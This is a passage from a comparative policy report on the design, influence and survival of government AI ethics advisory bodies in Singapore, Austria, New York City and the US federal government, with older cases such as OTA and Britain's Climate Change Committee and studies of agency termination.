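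Denmark therefore has a durable council with many publications, and it had an earlier, short-lived group whose work led to a law. Comparing them is a little unfair to the council, because the group worked for ministers who wanted proposals they could announce, and it could propose the easiest reforms first. As a permanent adviser, the council has to deal with whatever comes next, including bills the government would prefer to pass quickly.

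### Singapore

Singapore announced its Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data on 5 June 2018. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industries, presented it as one of three linked initiatives. According to IMDA (2018), the other two were a five-year research programme based at Singapore Management University and a discussion paper for the council to use in its work. The paper came from the Personal Data Protection Commission, which is part of IMDA.

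The government appointed V. K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, to chair the council, which had no statutory basis. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the council would help the government develop ethical standards and issue advisories and codes of practice. Its members, listed in IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*, included executives of Google, Microsoft and the state investment company Temasek, as well as Professor Chan Heng Chee, a former Singaporean ambassador to the United States.

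Business was central to the council's work as well as its membership. IMDA expected members to talk to companies' ethics boards, to consumer representatives about what the public expected, and to investors about considering ethics when funding companies. It linked this work to the aim of making Singapore a leading centre for AI. Critics of the EU's expert group objected to a similar mix of company seats and economic aims. They had less reason to object in Singapore, because the government wanted voluntary guidance and was not asking the council to prepare a general law on AI.

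#### From a framework to a test

Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, about seven months after it announced the council. The framework's two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be centred on human beings. It offers companies guidance in four areas: internal responsibility for AI, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers and others.

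Under the guidance's section on human involvement, a company estimates how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. It then chooses whether a person should make the final decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave the system to run alone. An online shop recommending products could reasonably let its system run alone, because a bad recommendation does little damage. The method is simple enough for a small company, but the company makes both estimates itself and may have a commercial reason to keep them low.

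Officials then turned the framework into more specific instruments. A second edition in January 2020 came with a self-assessment guide and a collection of examples from companies. In May 2022 the agency released a pilot version of AI Verify, a testing toolkit.

AI Verify combines software tests with a checklist. A company supplies its model and a set of test data. The software can test fairness by comparing the model's error rates for different groups of people, explainability by measuring how much each input contributes to a result, and robustness by checking how much the results change when the data is altered. For subjects that software cannot easily measure, such as accountability and human oversight, staff answer questions about the company's procedures and cite documents as evidence. The toolkit then produces a report, which the company can share with customers or keep private.

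A report from AI Verify is more informative than a company's statement that it follows ethical principles, because another engineer can repeat the software tests. But the toolkit has no pass mark. Its publishers do not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias, and a company can withhold a report it dislikes. The first version was designed for models that classify things or predict numbers from tables and images, so it could not test a chatbot properly.

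In June 2023, as generative AI spread quickly, the agency made the code open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the AI company Aicadium joined the agency as leading members. The foundation is a non-profit company that the agency owns, so the government kept control while bringing in outside engineers. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models, and worked with the agency to publish a governance framework for generative AI.

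Singapore's instruments have also had influence abroad. In October 2023 the agency and the US standards agency NIST published a comparison of AI Verify with NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, so that companies could apply work done for one to the other. In February 2024 the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a guide to AI governance and ethics built around the same four areas as Singapore's framework. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and it makes the framework one of the most clearly copied products of the first wave. The guide is also voluntary, so its publication shows that governments accepted the approach but is little evidence of how companies behave.

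#### What the council contributed

It is hard to tell how much the council contributed to this success. The June 2018 discussion paper already contained the framework's two principles, and it was published when the government announced the council, with only the chairman named. Members could advise on the framework as it developed, and the company executives among them could say whether their own staff could use it. But officials had written the central ideas beforehand, and they also wrote the later versions and ran the toolkit.

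In Singapore, the agency that received the advice also drafted the document and carried it out, whereas in Britain and Germany an outside body wrote recommendations and then waited for a government to respond. Advice in Singapore could therefore take effect without a formal reply or a change of law. But outsiders cannot see which suggestions the agency rejected, or whether any member wanted stricter rules.

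The same closeness helps to explain why so little damage was done when the council became less visible. Like Britain's transparency standard, AI Verify had an owner with staff, a budget and an interest in keeping it up to date.

### Austria

Austria founded its council a year before most of the others. In August 2017 Jörg Leichtfried, the minister for transport, innovation and technology, presented the Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which the ministry also called the "robot council". The OECD's *AI in Austria* confirms that he established it. The council had no basis in legislation.

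The members were mainly academics. A fact sheet from the ministry, now abbreviated BMIMI (2017), named Erich Schweighofer, a specialist in law and information technology at the University of Vienna, among the members and promised a seat to the Federation of Austrian Industries. Martina Mara, a professor of robot psychology in Linz, was also a member. Sabine Köszegi of the Vienna University of Technology chaired the council, and she and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh later sat on the EU's expert group. This gave Austria's council a direct connection to the European guidelines, although two of the group's 52 members could not decide what the guidelines contained.

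The council (Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz) published a white paper in November 2018. It described itself as an advisory body of the ministry and the paper as its first written statement. The members set out the areas in which they thought Austria should act first. The government was then preparing a national AI strategy, which it adopted in 2021 as AIM AT 2030.

The council could contribute its advice to the strategy, but the strategy is weak evidence of the council's influence. Ministers had already decided to write a strategy, many other experts contributed, and almost every European government was producing a similar document.

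The Austrian council was no longer functioning when parliament created a replacement in 2024. It had been fragile from the start. Austria held an election two months after Leichtfried presented the council, and his party left government that December. By January 2020 the ministry had its fifth minister since the council's founding, counting two who served in short-lived administrations in 2019. Because one minister had appointed the council for a limited period, a successor could let it lapse by making no new appointments. The British centre's outside board ended this way.

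In early 2024 parliament created the robot council's replacement, an AI advisory board, by amending the law on KommAustria, the communications regulator. The amendment also set up an AI service desk at RTR, the company that supports the regulator, to answer questions from businesses and the public about the coming EU rules. The board advises the government and the service desk on technical, ethical and social questions. The robot council had little to do once its white paper was finished and the strategy was under way. The new board's work is tied to the AI Act, and questions about the Act will keep arising whichever party is in office.

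In one of its early recommendations, the board joined FORWIT, the national council for research and innovation, in calling on the next federal government to revise the AIM AT 2030 strategy completely. The two bodies wanted AI to be a priority throughout the economy, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and asked ministers to consider its electricity demand and effects on society.

The recommendation suggests that the strategy was outdated. The government had adopted it in 2021, before language models came into general use, and three years later its own statutory advisers wanted a new one. The recommendation is also a fair test of how much the board's legal status matters, because the law protects the board from a minister's neglect but doesn't compel the government to rewrite the strategy.

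## Two American bodies created by law in 2018

The two temporary bodies created by law, New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had very different results. The task force studied the city's algorithms for 18 months without obtaining a list of them, and the city still had no complete list in 2026. The commission drafted legislation, and Congress adopted some of its proposals before the commission closed. A later body, the National AI Advisory Committee, is permanent under federal law, but it is unclear whether it still meets.

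| | New York task force | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Local Law 49 of 2018 | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 |
| Who chose the members | The mayor | Leaders of congressional committees (12), the defence secretary (2) and the commerce secretary (1) |
| Members | 20 | 15 |
| Resources | No budget in the law; help from city staff | Up to $10 million at first; its own staff |
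| Final report | November 2019, 36 pages | March 2021, 756 pages |
| End date | 60 days after the report | October 2021, after a one-year extension |

### From source code to a study

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct the police. His proposal would also have let people submit data to see what result a system gave. Critics warned that publication could help hackers and cheats and reveal software companies' trade secrets. In December 2017 the council instead passed a bill calling for a study, according to InfoQ's *New York Creates Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Making* (2018).

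The full text of the law is in the final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019). It required recommendations on six subjects:

- which systems the city should apply new procedures to;
- how someone affected by an automated decision could get an explanation;
- how to find out whether a system had a disproportionate effect on people of a particular race, age, gender or other protected group;
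- what to do when such a system harmed someone;
- what to publish about each system so that the public could assess it;
- whether the city could archive its systems and their data.

The mandate was more precise than those of most European ethics bodies, but the law gave the members few means of carrying it out. Mayor Bill de Blasio chose all of them, including the chair. Agencies did not have to answer the members' questions. The law also did not require anyone to disclose information that was proprietary, or whose release would break other laws, interfere with police operations or endanger public safety. These exemptions in Vacca's second bill matched the objections to his first.

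Nine of the 20 members, including the chair and both co-chairs, represented city agencies or offices. The police, the education department and the child welfare agency had seats. The other members were mostly academics and civil rights advocates. All the members were volunteers with other jobs.

### No list of systems

The law defined an automated decision system as any computerised algorithm used to make or help make a decision. Read literally, this could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it would cover every important tool. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the council had been worried about. The members considered alternatives for many months without agreeing on one.

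The city did not give the task force a list of the tools in use, which would have made the discussion more practical by letting members ask which tools deserved attention. In April 2019, eleven months after their appointment, Solon Barocas of Cornell University and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University (NYU) complained to the council that officials had not given the task force information about any system. The Verge reported on the dispute that month. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the city official who chaired the task force, said examples were on the way.

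Agencies would have had to decide which of a great many programs met a vague definition, and contracts with suppliers protected some of the details. These difficulties were real, but they did not justify withholding every example for almost a year, since the city could have started with tools whose use was already public.

City lawyers eventually approved four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. None came from the child welfare agency, although it used an algorithm to identify children at higher risk of violence. That tool has drawn criticism because it considers neighbourhood and family size, which are linked to income, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). Without a full list, the members could not tell whether the four systems they saw were typical.

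The task force took almost a year to hold its first public meeting. It then ran two forums and a series of smaller sessions across the five boroughs, and collected more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported that several outside groups had offered help and been ignored, and that at least one member had left.

### The report and the shadow report

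The task force's main recommendation in November 2019 was a central body, called an "Organizational Structure", to oversee the city's algorithms. It would need its own staff and money. It would decide which systems deserved priority, advise agencies, collect information from them and run a website where people could ask about particular decisions. Agencies would report on their highest-priority systems first, and the city would publish those reports where the law allowed.

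This was a reasonable first step, but the council had asked for procedures, and the members mostly recommended that the new body write them. The body would, for instance, develop protocols for detecting discrimination that at least compared outcomes and error rates between groups. It would also write guidelines on answering people who questioned an automated decision. The members listed archiving among the unresolved topics.

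The task force acknowledged that, to reach consensus, it had sometimes chosen general wording over more specific alternatives, much as the EU's expert group had done with its red lines. Some members wanted the central body to have enforcement powers, or wanted agencies to publish detailed technical information and evaluations. Others disagreed about the powers, or feared that too much detail would suggest more certainty than the task force had.

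PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) reported that several task force members wished they had accomplished more. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* covered the city's defence against one member's public criticism.

On 4 December 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at NYU, published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report edited by the institute's policy director, Rashida Richardson. Campaigners usually write shadow reports in response to an official document, but Richardson (2019) explained that the authors wrote this one in anticipation of the city's report and did not formally review it. They gave their own account of the process and made recommendations for other cities. According to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019), they were less satisfied than the task force with its public engagement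 and wanted more urgent policy changes.

The institute's co-founder, Meredith Whittaker, sat on the task force. Her membership probably helped the institute understand the process better, but it also gave the institute a stake in how people judged the process.

### An officer without a budget

De Blasio acted on the main recommendation, though on a small scale. When the report came out, he created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, StateScoop reported. A city spokesperson said the officer would continue the task force's work. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), Richardson called the post an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something".

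The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, raised more specific objections in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). The city had not set aside money for the officer or any supporting staff, and nothing guaranteed that the officer would get a full list of systems. The new officer could therefore face the same obstacle as the task force.

The post lasted just over two years. In January 2022 de Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, merged the city's technology offices into a single Office of Technology and Innovation, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*. Adams's administration cut the officer's post that year, and the new office took over its duties, as a larger department had done in Britain.

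The most lasting result of this period is an annual list of tools, which the city has had to publish since 2020. Local Law 35 of 2022 put the agencies' reporting duty into legislation. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) describes entries from the list for 2025. They range from a decades-old model that matches ambulance crews with hospitals to a tool that analyses residents' photos and videos of idling cars and suggests whether the drivers broke the law, though staff make the final decision.

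An entry like this gives residents something to question, but others are less useful. The entry for HELIX, a health department tool, notes that staff can ask it general questions but gives little detail about what they ask. Another describes security cameras that detect people entering restricted areas but doesn't make clear where the city has installed them. The list also depends on agencies reporting their own tools, a weakness it shares with Britain's register of algorithms.

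In February 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city lacked an effective framework for governing AI (City & State's *State comptroller* (2023)). That October the Adams administration published an AI action plan with 37 goals. Two years later the technology office said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but it was unclear how many it had completed. Stoyanovich said of the city's record that it "really pains me to see that we're not very far along" (NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*).

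### The council tries again

On 25 November 2025 the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. The main bill, which passed 48 to 0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The office will assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, take complaints from the public, order corrections and report to the council and the mayor. The second bill sets minimum standards for agencies' use of AI, and the third requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed. The bills became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*.

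Much of this resembles what the task force proposed in 2019, including the central body, the risk assessments and the public platform. The council also gave the office a power of correction, although the task force's members had been unable to agree on enforcement. Given the similarities, the 2019 report probably had some influence. But by 2025 the council also had a critical state audit and years of complaints from campaigners, so the task force deserves only part of the credit.

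Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member who sponsored two of the bills, argued that the earlier efforts had lacked staff. "You cannot govern technology with wishful thinking," she said. "You need people." Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project thought the bills still left too much open because they did not set standards for using AI or criteria for an audit. John Paul Farmer, a chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked whether the office would be part of the city's real decisions and work quickly enough for agencies.

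The city had to create the office by June 2026 but missed the deadline. By late August it had budgeted for six posts and announced nothing further, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). In a follow-up audit that month, DiNapoli found that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations. It had formed a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary and it still had no complete inventory of AI tools. The technology office replied that its March list included a record number of tools.

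City & State (2026) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had hired Richardson, one of the city's strongest critics, as a senior adviser on technology.

In December 2025 the council also passed a bill for another temporary task force, a group of city agencies that would study how AI and other algorithmic tools affect city employees, as QNS (2025) reported. The law expires when the group submits its report, according to the text certified by the New York City Council (2025). The group has a narrower subject than the 2018 task force, and its members may find it easier to get facts from their own agencies than outside academics did.

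### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on AI was a security body with an ethics remit. Congress asked it how the United States could keep its technological advantage in AI, and told it to consider the ethics of using AI in defence and the risks under the laws of war. In August 2018, President Donald Trump signed the act that created it.

Lawmakers from both parties chose most of the commissioners, with the chair and the senior minority member of each of six congressional committees appointing one. The commissioners elected Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chair. Other commissioners included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

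The commission could hire staff and borrow officials from other agencies. Yll Bajraktari, who had worked at the Pentagon and the White House, ran the staff. Government departments gave the commissioners briefings, some of them classified, while New York's members were still waiting to learn which algorithms the city used.

#### How advice became law

The commission's recommendations became law mainly through the annual defence authorisation act. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and lawmakers often add other measures to it. The armed services committees write much of the bill, and their leaders had appointed some of the commissioners, so they knew the people giving the advice and could use it in the bill.

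The commission issued recommendations in instalments during 2020, in time for that year's bill, rather than holding them all for its final report. It supplied draft legislative text for many of them, so a congressional aide could edit a clause that already named an official and a duty instead of working out how to turn a general proposal into law. New York's council, by contrast, received proposals for an "Organizational Structure" whose powers the members had not agreed.

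Several provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2021 follow the commission's advice, at least in part:

- The commission wanted the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the defence secretary. Congress placed the centre under the deputy secretary.
- It proposed a steering committee of senior defence and intelligence officials on emerging technology. Congress authorised the defence secretary to set up such a committee but did not require it.
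- It recommended a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress created a task force to plan one, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. Universities had campaigned for the same idea.

It is hard to count reliably how many of the commission's recommendations became law. The commission kept its own count and had an interest in counting generously. The change to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, for example, could count as a success because Congress raised the centre's status, or as a failure because Congress chose a different official. Some provisions may also have come from members of Congress who would have proposed them anyway. The individual clauses are better evidence than any total, because readers can compare each dated recommendation with the text of the act.

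The commission's final report of March 2021 made some larger proposals, including an academy to train technologists for government and a White House council on technological competition, led by the vice-president. But Congress created neither in the years that followed.

The commission's ethical advice is also harder to trace into law. The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the government's 2022 nuclear policy review included a commitment to human involvement. But this was already American practice, so the review is weak evidence of the commission's influence. The commissioners also recommended risk assessments and stronger oversight to protect civil liberties when security agencies used AI, though they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which many campaigners considered the most important ethical safeguard.

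The commission had an easier political task than the New York task force. Many of its proposals offered agencies money, posts or authority, and both parties supported competing with China. The New York task force was considering new duties and public scrutiny for agencies that were represented on it. The draft legislation helped the commission, but might have achieved much less for a body asking the Pentagon to disclose its algorithms.

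#### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

The commission did much of its early work in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access to its records and meetings. In December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that the law on open advisory committees also applied. The commission held a public meeting by video the following month, but by then it had sent Congress its first recommendations.

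Critics also objected to its membership. People from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all sold cloud services, advised on how the government should buy and use AI. During the commission's first year, Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. When Schmidt became the commission's chair, he still sat on the board of Google's parent company and held a large stake in it.

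In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in more than 50 AI companies, personally or through his investment firms, while he led the commission. CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules. Commissioners filed financial disclosures with the government, but the public could not readily see them. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Pentagon how it had handled possible conflicts of interest.

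The commission needed people who understood the industry, and most experts had financial ties to it. Publishing the disclosures would have let outsiders judge whether a recommendation favoured a commissioner's company. A duty to publish matters more when advisers draft laws, because a small wording change can be worth a great deal to a supplier and is easy for others to miss.

The commission closed in October 2021. The same month, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation led by Bajraktari, to continue work on the same subjects. The commission's network and ideas therefore survived, but the new organisation did not have the duties of openness that McFadden had imposed on the commission.

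### The National AI Advisory Committee

The defence act for fiscal 2021 also created the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president and the White House's AI office on subjects including research, jobs, safety and civil rights. The act requires the committee to have a subcommittee on police use of AI. Most federal advisory committees end after two years unless the government renews them, but Congress exempted this one.

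The Commerce Department appoints the committee's members. Administrative support came from NIST, the department's standards agency, which later housed the US AI Safety Institute. Congress wanted a first report within a year of the act, by January 2022, but the department did not announce the 27 members until that April, so the committee missed the deadline.

In its May 2023 report, the committee urged the government to make more use of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October relied heavily on NIST, which is consistent with the committee's advice but does not show that the advice was the reason. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

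The committee's first members had three-year terms, which would have ended in spring 2025 unless the department extended or renewed them. There is no clear sign that the committee is still meeting or that Congress has abolished it.

Trump gave the committee no role in his first major decisions on AI. On 23 January 2025 he ordered White House advisers to prepare an AI action plan, and his order did not mention the committee. The same day he re-established a separate council of advisers on science and technology, with his AI adviser, David Sacks, as one of its two chairs.

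The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, closed several of the department's advisory committees on statistics in early 2025. He could do this because they existed at the department's discretion. Ending the AI committee would require Congress to change the law, but Lutnick controls its appointments, and the act sets no penalty for leaving the seats empty.

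## Older advisory bodies and research on why agencies end

The AI ethics bodies are too few and too recent to show what makes an advisory body last. Advisory bodies in other fields have longer records, and political scientists have studied the survival of hundreds of public agencies. In the United States, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action. In Britain, advisory bodies were more likely to close than bodies that ran services or enforced rules. But Congress can still close a statutory body by cutting its funding, as it did with the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, without repealing the law that created it.

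### A law without an office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because most of the government's scientific advisers worked for the president. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts of the executive agencies.

The office had several protections that most of the AI ethics bodies lacked. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. Executive agencies had to supply the information the office requested, and the board could issue subpoenas. The office had its own staff, which Congress capped at 143 people from 1985. The staff set out options for members of Congress without recommending one, and produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office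 of Technology Assessment* (2020).

Supporters and opponents complained that the office was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes made its decision by then. Some Republicans also thought the office was biased, especially after it questioned President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Representative Rush Holt later replied that its analysts had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

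Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 election and began cutting the size of government, including Congress's own staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the office's budget, conceded that it had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. The office's budget had just reached a peak of $21.3 million. Congress gave it $3.6 million to close down over the next year and no funding after that.

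The law is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending act left it out. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that members of both parties introduced another bill to revive the office in autumn 2026.

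For years, Congress has had a law on the books for a technology assessment office that does not exist. Much of the work has moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO began with a pilot study of biometric border controls in 2002 and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019, when it set up a dedicated office with plans for 140 analysts. Congress had requested this work in reports attached to spending bills, without giving GAO specific legal authority for it. The proposed *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write the GAO office into law and make it permanent.

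The OTA case suggests that an advisory body needs people who will defend its budget. Some critics said OTA mainly served its board, which left it with a narrow base of support when control of Congress changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a revived office would likewise need members of Congress to find it useful enough to keep bringing it questions.

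### Bioethics in the United States and France

Congress created the first national bioethics commission in 1974, after newspapers revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The commission was temporary, but the law required the health secretary to publish each recommendation for comment, decide within 180 days of publication whether to act on it, and give reasons for any refusal. The commission closed in 1978. The principles for research on human subjects that it set out in the Belmont Report, along with its other recommendations, shaped federal rules that are still in use.

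Congress was less successful when it tried to set up a standing body. In 1985 it created a Biomedical Ethics Board of twelve members of Congress, modelled on OTA's board. The members took years to agree on whom to appoint to an advisory committee, and by 1990 a dispute over abortion had ended the board's work.

From the 1990s, presidents set up their own commissions by executive order. Bill Clinton's lasted from 1995 to 2001, George W. Bush's from 2001 to 2009 and Barack Obama's from 2009 to 2017. Obama's staff dismissed Bush's council a few months before its term ended, saying that the new president wanted more practical advice. Neither Donald Trump, in his first term, nor Joe Biden appointed a successor commission.

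One argument for this arrangement is that presidents are more likely to listen to advisers they have chosen. But each commission has to start again with new members and staff, and a new president has little reason to act on reports that a predecessor requested.

In France, by contrast, President François Mitterrand created the national bioethics committee by decree in 1983, and parliament wrote it into law in 1994. By then the committee had won acceptance and survived two changes of government from left to right, so the statute cannot explain how it lasted its first eleven years. The French digital ethics committee, which still rests on a decree, may also have to win acceptance before parliament gives it legal protection.

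Politics also made survival easier in France. American commissions dealt with embryos and cloning while the two main parties were fighting over abortion, and a president could expect supporters to care who sat on the commissions. The French committee's legal form therefore does not explain the whole difference.

### Two British advisers

Like the later Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Britain's Human Genetics Commission, founded in 1999, was a non-statutory expert committee that advised ministers on the social and ethical effects of a new technology. In 2002 the commission recommended making it a crime to test someone's DNA without consent, and Parliament created such an offence in the Human Tissue Act 2004.

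This did not save the commission when a new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats reviewed 901 public bodies in 2010. To survive, a body had to perform a technical function, make impartial decisions about public money, or establish facts independently of politicians. An expert commission on genetics could reasonably have claimed to meet the first or third test, but *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) recounts that a parliamentary committee found departments had applied the tests inconsistently. The commission closed in 2012, and the government replaced it with a committee of experts inside the health department.

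Ministers could do this without Parliament. But they needed a new act to abolish many of the statutory bodies on their list, and it went through long delays and many amendments.

The Climate Change Committee, which advises on cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate, survived the same review. Parliament had created it in the Climate Change Act 2008. Under the Act, the committee reports to Parliament on the country's progress by the end of June each year, and the government must reply by 15 October. The committee also recommends limits on emissions over five-year periods, and ministers who set a different limit must publish their reasons.

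The government can still reject the advice, but it has to do so openly and on a date set by law. The data ethics centre had only a ministerial promise of a reply. Courts can also enforce the Act. Campaigners won cases in 2022 and 2024 over other duties in it, when judges found the government's climate plans inadequate.

The committee's clearest success came in May 2019, when it recommended that Britain as a whole cut its net emissions to zero by 2050. Parliament wrote that target into law the following month. The committee was not the only cause, since ministers had asked for the advice and were under pressure from protesters.

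An AI adviser could not simply copy this model, because the Climate Change Committee measures progress against a legal target in tonnes of greenhouse gas, and nobody has an equivalent measure for the ethical use of AI. The statute also has limits. The committee went about two years without a permanent chair after June 2023, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party returned to power.

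### What the large studies found

These cases are well known partly because they ended dramatically or lasted unusually long. Studies of whole populations of agencies avoid that problem.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official manual to trace agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He estimated the risk that an existing agency would close in a given year, and how that risk varied with the agency's legal basis and the party in power. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had closed by the end of 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis printed 62%.

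*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) applied similar methods to Britain's executive agencies, the units of government departments that deliver services such as issuing driving licences, between 1989 and 2012. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) studied bodies that were meant to have some independence from ministers, including many advisory committees. O'Leary examined which bodies the coalition planned to keep in 2010, and his main analysis covered 618 of them.

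| Study | Bodies covered | Legal basis or type | Change of party or minister | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, without purely advisory ones | Statute: about half the yearly risk of closure | President from the other party: risk about 67% higher | Not tested |
| James and colleagues | UK executive agencies | Agencies normally have no statute of their own | Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created | All belong to departments |
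| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | Executive bodies: about half the yearly risk of advisory ones | Political distance from the founding government: no effect | All at arm's length from ministers |
| O’Leary | UK bodies in the 2010 review | Advisory bodies: odds of losing their place nearly five times higher | Party that founded the body: no effect | Not tested |

#### Statute

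Lewis's result is the best statistical evidence that a statute protects an agency, plausibly because a president cannot repeal a law alone. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found no such effect, but its sample left out agencies that were both created and closed between 1923 and 1973. Lewis's estimate may still overstate the statute's own effect, because Congress is more likely to legislate for an agency that already has broad support, much as the French parliament did for the bioethics committee.

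The protection is also weakest after a full change in party control, when agencies need it most. If one party created an agency while controlling both Congress and the White House, the risk of closure more than tripled once the other party controlled both. Closing OTA did not require a change of president, because the office worked for Congress and Congress paid for it.

#### Parties and ministers

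The British studies differ from the American one on party politics. Greasley and Hanretty found almost no effect, though they had expected a strong one because a new British government usually controls Parliament and can close what it likes. They suggest that the parties may hold back for fear of retaliation when they next lose office, or that agencies adapt to new ministers well enough to be left alone. Right-wing governments did close more bodies at ordinary levels of public debt, whichever party had founded them.

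A change of minister may matter more than a change of party. James and colleagues found that ministers wanted to make their mark by ending their predecessors' agencies, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others, and replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

The end of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) followed a similar pattern, although it was a whole ministry. The Conservative Rishi Sunak created the department and Labour kept it, but a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke it up. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department was just becoming established.

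#### Location

None of these studies cleanly tests whether a body lasts longer inside or outside a department. Lewis came closest in a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), which found that agencies insulated from the president's control were more durable. Insulation can mean placing an agency outside the main departments, but it also includes features such as fixed terms for board members. Lewis had also cited research by Kenneth Meier suggesting that regulators inside departments have a more favourable environment than independent commissions. The evidence is too limited to settle where a government should put an adviser.

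#### Why advisory bodies are easy to close

Executive agencies are a poor guide to how long advisory committees last. They have customers, large staffs and performance targets, and some charge fees. James and colleagues found that agencies less dependent on public money were somewhat more likely to survive, but a committee of unpaid experts has no income to protect it. Greasley and Hanretty left executive agencies out of their study because governments create them to deliver services efficiently rather than to gain credibility from independent judgement.

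According to O'Leary, advisory bodies were cut in 2010 because they were easy to abolish. Most had no employees or offices of their own. Few people outside government depended on them, and he doubted that anyone would campaign to save the Government Hospitality Committee on the Purchase of Wines. Ministers could also keep a body's experts by turning it into a departmental panel, as they did with the Human Genetics Commission and later with the data ethics centre's board. He did not think legal status explained the losses, because some of the advisory bodies were set up by statute and others were not.

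His study covers one unusual year. *Democratic Accountability and the Politics of Mass Administrative Reorganization* (2016) argues that governments face different incentives when they reorganise many agencies at once. In 2010 ministers wanted to announce many closures, and closing small committees was the quickest way to do so. But Greasley and Hanretty also found that advisory bodies were at greater risk over 23 ordinary years, so the result does not depend on the 2010 closures alone.

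All four studies also count closures, but a body can lose its purpose without closing. The coalition considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency in 2010, but kept it and removed its responsibility for food labelling. The British data ethics centre would be just as hard to record. Lewis did not count a change of name alone as a closure, so by his definition the centre ended in January 2025. Greasley and Hanretty treated renaming as a possible break, which could move the date to February 2024. Neither definition would capture the centre's loss of its promised statute in September 2021.

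## Which design features went with survival and influence

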